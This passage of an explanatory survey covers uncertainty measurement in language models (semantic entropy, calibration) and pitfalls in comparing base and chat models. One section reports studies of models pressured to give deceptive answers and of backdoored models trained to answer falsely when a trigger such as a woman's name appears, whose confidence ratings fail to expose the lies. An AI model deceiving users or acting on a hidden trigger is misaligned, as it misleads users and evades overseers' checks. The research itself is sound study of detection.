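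### Counting meanings instead of strings

Kuhn and colleagues turned their grouping of answers by meaning into a measure of uncertainty called semantic entropy. The tester samples several answers to a question (fewer than 20 are often enough), groups those that imply each other, and computes the entropy over the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), over all groups c

If token probabilities are available, the tester can weight each answer by its probability, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives a simpler version that works with any model that can write answers, in which a group's probability is the share of sampled answers in that group.

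Suppose a tester samples ten answers about the capital of Australia from each of two models:

| Answers | Entropy by string | Entropy by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 "Canberra", 3 "It's Canberra", 3 "The capital is Canberra" | 1.09 | 0 |
| 4 "Canberra", 3 "Sydney", 3 "Melbourne" | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The maximum entropy for three strings is 1.10, so by string both models look almost as uncertain as possible.

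In Kuhn and colleagues' tests on base models, semantic entropy was better than ordinary entropy at predicting which answers were right. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that a model produces arbitrarily. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, so the method misses the error. It can also miss uncertainty that appears only when the question is reworded. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), wording affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. Sampling answers to several paraphrases may therefore give a better estimate of a chat model's uncertainty.

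### Are written answers calibrated?

Nakkiran and colleagues used the same kind of grouping to test calibration. They sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size and whether they wrote one word or a full sentence. Many chat models were overconfident. Since this test groups answers by meaning, a preference for certain wordings can't explain the difference. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had DPO. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss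 and DPO doesn't.

Base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. Their most common final answer was almost always right on the easier set, but many samples ended in other answers. For example, a model might reach the right answer in only 60% of its attempts at each problem, yet its most common answer would be right on nearly every problem. Chat models that reasoned were also underconfident on the easier problems, but they were overconfident on the harder ones.

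Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model can match its confidence to its accuracy only if it can predict its own final answers before it starts writing. They trained small additions to Qwen2.5 base models to make this prediction. Where the prediction was more accurate, the original model was usually better calibrated. A model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict which answer it will reach.

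Reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), a GLM reasoning model trained with both supervised examples and reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.12 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.146 for its base model. DeepMath-Zero, trained with only reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.156, 0.042 higher than its counterpart without reasoning training. Two pairs of models are too few to separate the effect of the training stages from other differences.

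Developers can also make calibration part of the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for right answers. It also proposes rewarding agreement in meaning between the model's samples, but only to the extent that this agreement indicates a right answer. The aim is for a model's answers to be consistent when they are right and to vary when they are wrong.

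### When the odds are in the prompt

If the prompt states the odds, a tester can compare them directly with the model's probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) describe a blind draw from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of red should be about 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

The researchers told the chat models to match the numbers in the prompt and counted different spellings of a colour together. Chat training raised the option mass, which went from 0.54 to nearly 1 for Gemma 2 27B on the marble questions. But it also concentrated that probability on one colour. On average, the chat versions had less than half the entropy implied by the odds.

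A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour did better than every chat model. Its average distance from the right odds was 0.15, compared with 0.30 for the best model, GPT-3.5. Some models barely used the numbers. When the prompt listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini gave purple most of the probability for all 100 combinations of numbers.

As with the letter probabilities in the opinion surveys, a probability of 99.7% for red may mean only that the model is nearly certain, correctly, that red is the *more likely* colour. Chat training also doesn't seem to remove knowledge of real-world frequencies. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this knowledge in six pairs of models, and each chat version did at least as well as its base version, though all the models did poorly.

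### Confidence in deceptive answers

If a model gives an answer it would rate as false, its confidence might reveal the deception. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidently Deceptive* with scenarios that pressured models to mislead, for example through conflicting incentives. A second model read each response and its reasoning and flagged the deceptive ones. The researchers then compared two measures of confidence: the average probability of the response's tokens, and the model's written rating of how likely its answer was to be correct.

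When the models were not told to lie, the written rating separated deceptive responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Token probability did worse for both models. It did better than the written rating for GPT-OSS-20B on one benchmark, but that result is based on only 33 deceptive responses. The average token probability also covered the reasoning and the written ratings, so it probably depended more on how predictable the wording was than on whether the answer was true.

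Asking a model to rate its answers also has limits. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained a trigger, such as a woman's name. One such model, a Qwen2.5-72B, gave its false answers an average rating of 0.87. Neither its written ratings nor its token probabilities distinguished false answers from true ones much better than chance, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.56.

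## How can a base model and its chat version be compared fairly?

Much of the evidence about chat training comes from comparing a base model with the chat model trained from it. The tester has to choose a prompt format, and no choice is neutral. Plain text suits the base model but puts the chat model in an unfamiliar format, and the chat template does the reverse. If each model gets its own format, then both the model and the prompt differ, and either could explain any difference in their results.

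Suppose a tester runs both models in both formats and gets these invented accuracies:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 50% |
| Chat model | 55% | 65% |

The base model scores 5 points higher than the chat model in plain text, and the chat model scores 15 points higher in the chat template. When each model uses its own format, the chat model leads by 5 points, because the template raises its accuracy by 10 points and more than makes up for the 5 points that chat training lost on plain text. A developer choosing a model for users mainly needs the comparison in each model's own format, but a researcher who wants to know what the training changed needs both models' scores in both formats.

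### Swapping the formats

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ran all four combinations in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They tested how well 120 pairs of open-weight models predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. In some games, people bargained over a sum of money, negotiated a price or decided whether to trust a seller. The others were the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate with or betray the other, and a similar game about coordination.

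Each prompt gave the rules, the person's role and the history of the game. It ended with an unfinished field in JSON, a format for structured data, so that the next token should be a decision such as "accept" or "reject". The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the permitted decisions so that they added up to 1. They then measured the correlation between the predicted probability of accepting and people's actual decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won.

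A pair was excluded from a game if either model's average option mass was below 80% or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons.

| Formats | Base wins for each chat win |
|---|---|
| Each model in its own format | 9.7 (213 to 22) |
| Both in plain text | 5.0 |
| Both in the chat template | 5.3 |

The base models' lead over their chat versions shrinks when both use the same format, so the format probably explains part of it. But the base models still win about five times as often as the chat versions, even in a template they weren't trained on.

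The ratio also depends on the exclusions. Without them, the base models win 380 comparisons to 100, or 3.8 to 1. Most of the difference comes from the correlation rule, which removes cases that neither model predicts well and where luck has more influence on which model wins. The rule treats both models alike, so it exaggerates the lead but doesn't create it. The base models also won most of the comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, so the lead doesn't depend on one developer's models.

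A ratio of wins doesn't show how large each win is. In bargaining, the wins were substantial, with a median difference in correlation of 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

Shapira and colleagues also varied the wording, for example by telling the model to act selfishly or to predict what a participant decided. Across ten versions of the prompt, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Changing the prompt's ending mattered much more. When the researchers replaced the JSON field with an unstructured ending such as "Answer:", the base models' option mass fell from about 90% to below 10%. They would have had almost no valid comparisons if they had used only that ending.

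### Why did the base models predict people better?

The chat models did better when there were no earlier rounds. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. They also won the first round of the longer games, by 130 comparisons to 88 across bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. Only their lead in bargaining was statistically significant. From the second round on, the base models won by 169 to 13.

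Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards predicting how people *should* behave. Raters reward fair, cooperative and socially appropriate responses, and chat training shifts the model's predictions towards such behaviour. In single-round games, people's choices are fairly close to what theory recommends, with a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The chat models' predictions correlated more strongly with that equilibrium (0.41) than the base models' did (0.28). Over many rounds, people bluff, retaliate and return favours, which the base models predict better.

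The reversal is evidence against the simpler explanation that chat training makes models lose what they had learned about people, because that loss should have hurt the chat models in every kind of game. Chat training probably also does more than concentrate the probabilities on fewer answers. In bargaining, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation with people's decisions was 0.39 for the base model and −0.27 for the chat version. Concentration alone is unlikely to reverse the sign, because it would normally leave the decisions in the same order, from the least likely acceptance to the most likely.

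Base models may just be better at continuing a pattern, and this explanation is harder to rule out. After a few rounds, the prompt contains the person's earlier choices, which a base model can extend, while a chat model may give the choice it would recommend. This would also explain why base models have no advantage in the first round. Chat models lost 105 to 3 even when prompted to predict a participant's decision, but they may not have followed that instruction. The researchers leave open which feature of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

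Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar effect in transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a word such as "seaplane" existed and another if it didn't. The researchers measured the log-likelihood each model gave to the keys people pressed. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison, but the average difference for instruction-tuned models was small (0.11 standard deviations). The chat models' top predictions were also less accurate, so concentrated probabilities can't be the only cause of their lower scores.

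Binz and colleagues used plain text for every model in their main tests because even the chat models did consistently better with it than with their own templates. If the researchers had tested each model only in its own format, they would have attributed some of the template's effect to chat training.

The difference between base and chat models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. But further training can also improve predictions of people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on some of these experiments, improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data.

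### Mathematics with and without examples

Worked examples can change the result of a comparison as much as the template can. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested models with no worked examples and with eight on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each model tried each problem 20 times, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

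| Model | Base, no examples | Chat, no examples | Base, eight examples | Chat, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% |

Without examples, the chat versions of the five larger models scored 27 to 33 points below their base models. With eight examples, the differences were less than 4 points. Munjal and colleagues suggest that chat models rely more on examples to bring out their reasoning.

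However, the test procedure differed between the base and chat models. Each base model made 20 attempts, each starting with a different first token and continuing with greedy decoding. A small language model then extracted the first answer from each output. The chat models sampled their attempts at a temperature of 0.05 and had to give their reasoning and answer in JSON.

At that temperature, a token that is normally twice as likely as another becomes about a million times as likely, so the 20 attempts would have been nearly identical. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, but still only a 10% chance if all 20 attempts are the same. The scoring method therefore gave the base models a large advantage.

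This advantage doesn't explain why the chat models caught up when they had examples. Four chat models, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, all scored between 67% and 70% without examples and about 96% or 97% with them. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to have the same weakness in reasoning. They may instead have had the same trouble with the required format until the examples showed them how to use it.

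The program that marks the answers can also create a gap. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, a standard grader based on pattern matching put Qwen3 14B's base model 10.8 points ahead of its chat version. Grading with Math-Verify instead reduced that lead to 0.8 points and eliminated a 12.4-point lead for Qwen3 8B's base model.

Both programs made mistakes. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both programs rejected "C" because the reference answer had the letter in brackets with a formatting command.

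Munjal and colleagues also report that base models did better on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, but their tables seem to contain errors. The base version of Qwen3 8B, tested without examples, has exactly the same scores in all seven categories as the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, tested with one example.

### Completions and questions

One way to reduce the effect of format is to measure the probabilities at a point in the text where both models would naturally give the answer. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) did this with 41 open-weight models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta then moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". A model that keeps track of what David knows should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In other versions, David is present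 when Marta moves the wine, so the right answer is "fridge".

The predictions of 14 models depended reliably on what the character had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. Larger models did better. After the researchers accounted for parameter count and the amount of training text, chat models were not significantly better or worse than base models.

Because plain completions might put chat models at a disadvantage, Trott and colleagues retested the 21 chat models using each model's chat template. The user's turn ended by asking where David thinks the wine is, and the assistant's turn began with "David thinks the wine is in the". Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models did not improve. The template may have made little difference because a place was the natural next word in both versions. The templated version also added a question, so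 the small gain can't be credited to the template alone.

Not every task can be turned into a completion, and base models perform much worse on some question formats than others. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model learned to handle different kinds of factual questions during pretraining. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it could judge whether statements were true only much later in training. A true-or-false test can therefore greatly understate what a base model has learned.

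Base models can score close to zero on tests of free writing. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), human raters gave the base versions of Ministral 3 14B and DeepSeek V3 less than 3% of the available points for analysing literature and language. Their chat versions scored far higher, but they also had different prompts and output limits. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, chat training raised scores from zero on several tests of real-world frequencies. A model may score zero because it couldn't give a usable answer, so such a gain doesn't show that chat training added the knowledge.

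Comparing perplexity on a fixed text avoids the need for questions, but the result depends on the text chosen. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that the perplexity of Llama 2 7B's chat version was more than 4 points higher than that of its base model. Yet the researchers found 26 kinds of words and phrases that one model predicted better than the other, and the chat version was better on 17 of them. It was better at narrative styles and some common phrases, while the base model was better at source credits and archive formatting. A collection of stories and a collection of archived documents could therefore favour different models.

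### Practice with the test

A chat model may also do better because its training included similar tasks to those in the test. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of two early chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna, for examples of the tasks being tested. Both models improved on LLaMA, their base model, in tasks that had more than one example in that data. A tester who didn't check the data might have mistaken this for a general improvement. Base models may also have been trained on such tasks, because pretraining text contains questions and answers too.

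To reduce this advantage, a tester can train every model on the task before testing it, an approach called "train before test". Earlier studies trained the models on examples with known answers. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning that needs no such examples. The models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, a related mathematics test, before this training, but the two rankings agreed much better afterwards. This suggests that some of the earlier differences came from how familiar each model was with the task.

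The ranking of a base model and its chat version can also change. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (2024) reports that the base version of Llama 2 13B did better than the instruction-tuned version after researchers fine-tuned both on the test tasks. But this kind of test measures how well a model can learn a task, not which model was more useful before the extra training. That training also makes the base model more like a chat model.

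### Predicting the chat model from the base model

Before paying for chat training, developers would like to know which base model will become the best chat model. Judging by the formula for ideal RLHF, likelihoods should help, because a response's log-likelihood before RLHF is one of the terms in its log-likelihood afterward. If a model already gives good responses a higher probability than bad ones, RLHF has less to change.

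Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, tested this idea on 16 base models. They had one language model write a response that met a list of requirements and another of similar length that broke some of them, while a second language model checked both. For a prompt x, a good response y⁺ and a flawed response y⁻, they define the base model's score as

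S = share of pairs in which log p(y⁺ | x) > log p(y⁻ | x)

The scores had correlations above 0.9 with the chat versions' results on written answers across tests of medical advice, law and finance, complex instructions, and writing. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with the chat versions' results on medical advice.

In practice, however, each prompt gave the base model both responses, labelled A and B, after two worked examples, so the test also depended on whether a model could handle that format. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 41.4% on the easiest pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because some of its answers were neither A nor B. The models also ranged from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to do better both before and after chat training, so the correlation might be lower among models of similar size.

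Li and colleagues also trained three of the models with reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen3 4B finished ahead of Qwen2.5 7B, as its higher score had predicted, and Qwen2.5 14B finished first. This is encouraging, but a random ranking of three models would be right one time in six.

When models are the same size, perplexity is a poor guide to which will do better after supervised fine-tuning. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) tested this on 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, each pretrained differently. Using other measures from pretraining instead of perplexity to predict which of two versions would do better reduced the error rate by more than half.

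Written answers from the base model can also help. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) measured how often at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem was right. Models that did better on this measure before reinforcement learning generally did better afterwards too. For tasks with checkable answers, it directly measures whether the model produces correct answers that training can reinforce.

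Ordinary benchmarks sometimes also predict the ranking. In *No Second Run* (2026), the new model 801-30B-A3B came second to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both among the base models and after fine-tuning. But the base scores for one competitor, Gemma 4, were the best results from trying several prompts and scoring methods. As in the private tests on Arena, picking the best of several results inflates the score, so a fair comparison would give every model the same number of tries.

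### What to report

These problems suggest a minimum record for any comparison between a base model and its chat version:

| Item | What the tester should report |
|---|---|
| Format | The exact prompt for each model, and the results when the models swap formats |
| Template | The template's version, any system prompt or prefill, and whether reasoning was on |
| Examples | The worked examples, and the results with and without them |
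| Scoring rule | The strings scored and any length adjustment, or the decoding settings, number of attempts and grading program |
| Option mass | The average for each model and format, and the number of questions with low values |
| Refusals | The number for each model, and how they affected the score |
| Text | A random sample of complete responses from both models |

If some questions produce low option mass or a refusal, the tester should also compare the models on the questions that both could answer. Suppose the base model gets 70 of 100 questions right, while the chat model gives usable answers to only 60 and gets 48 of those right. The chat model then scores 80% on the questions it answered, and the base model scores 70% on all 100. But if the base model got 51 of the same 60 questions right, it scores 85% on them, 5 points higher than the chat model.

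The sample of text is the easiest item to leave out when the score comes from probabilities, but it can reveal problems that don't show up in the score. A few dozen responses would probably have shown whether the chat models in the GSM8K test were failing at arithmetic or at JSON. Rarer problems need a larger sample.
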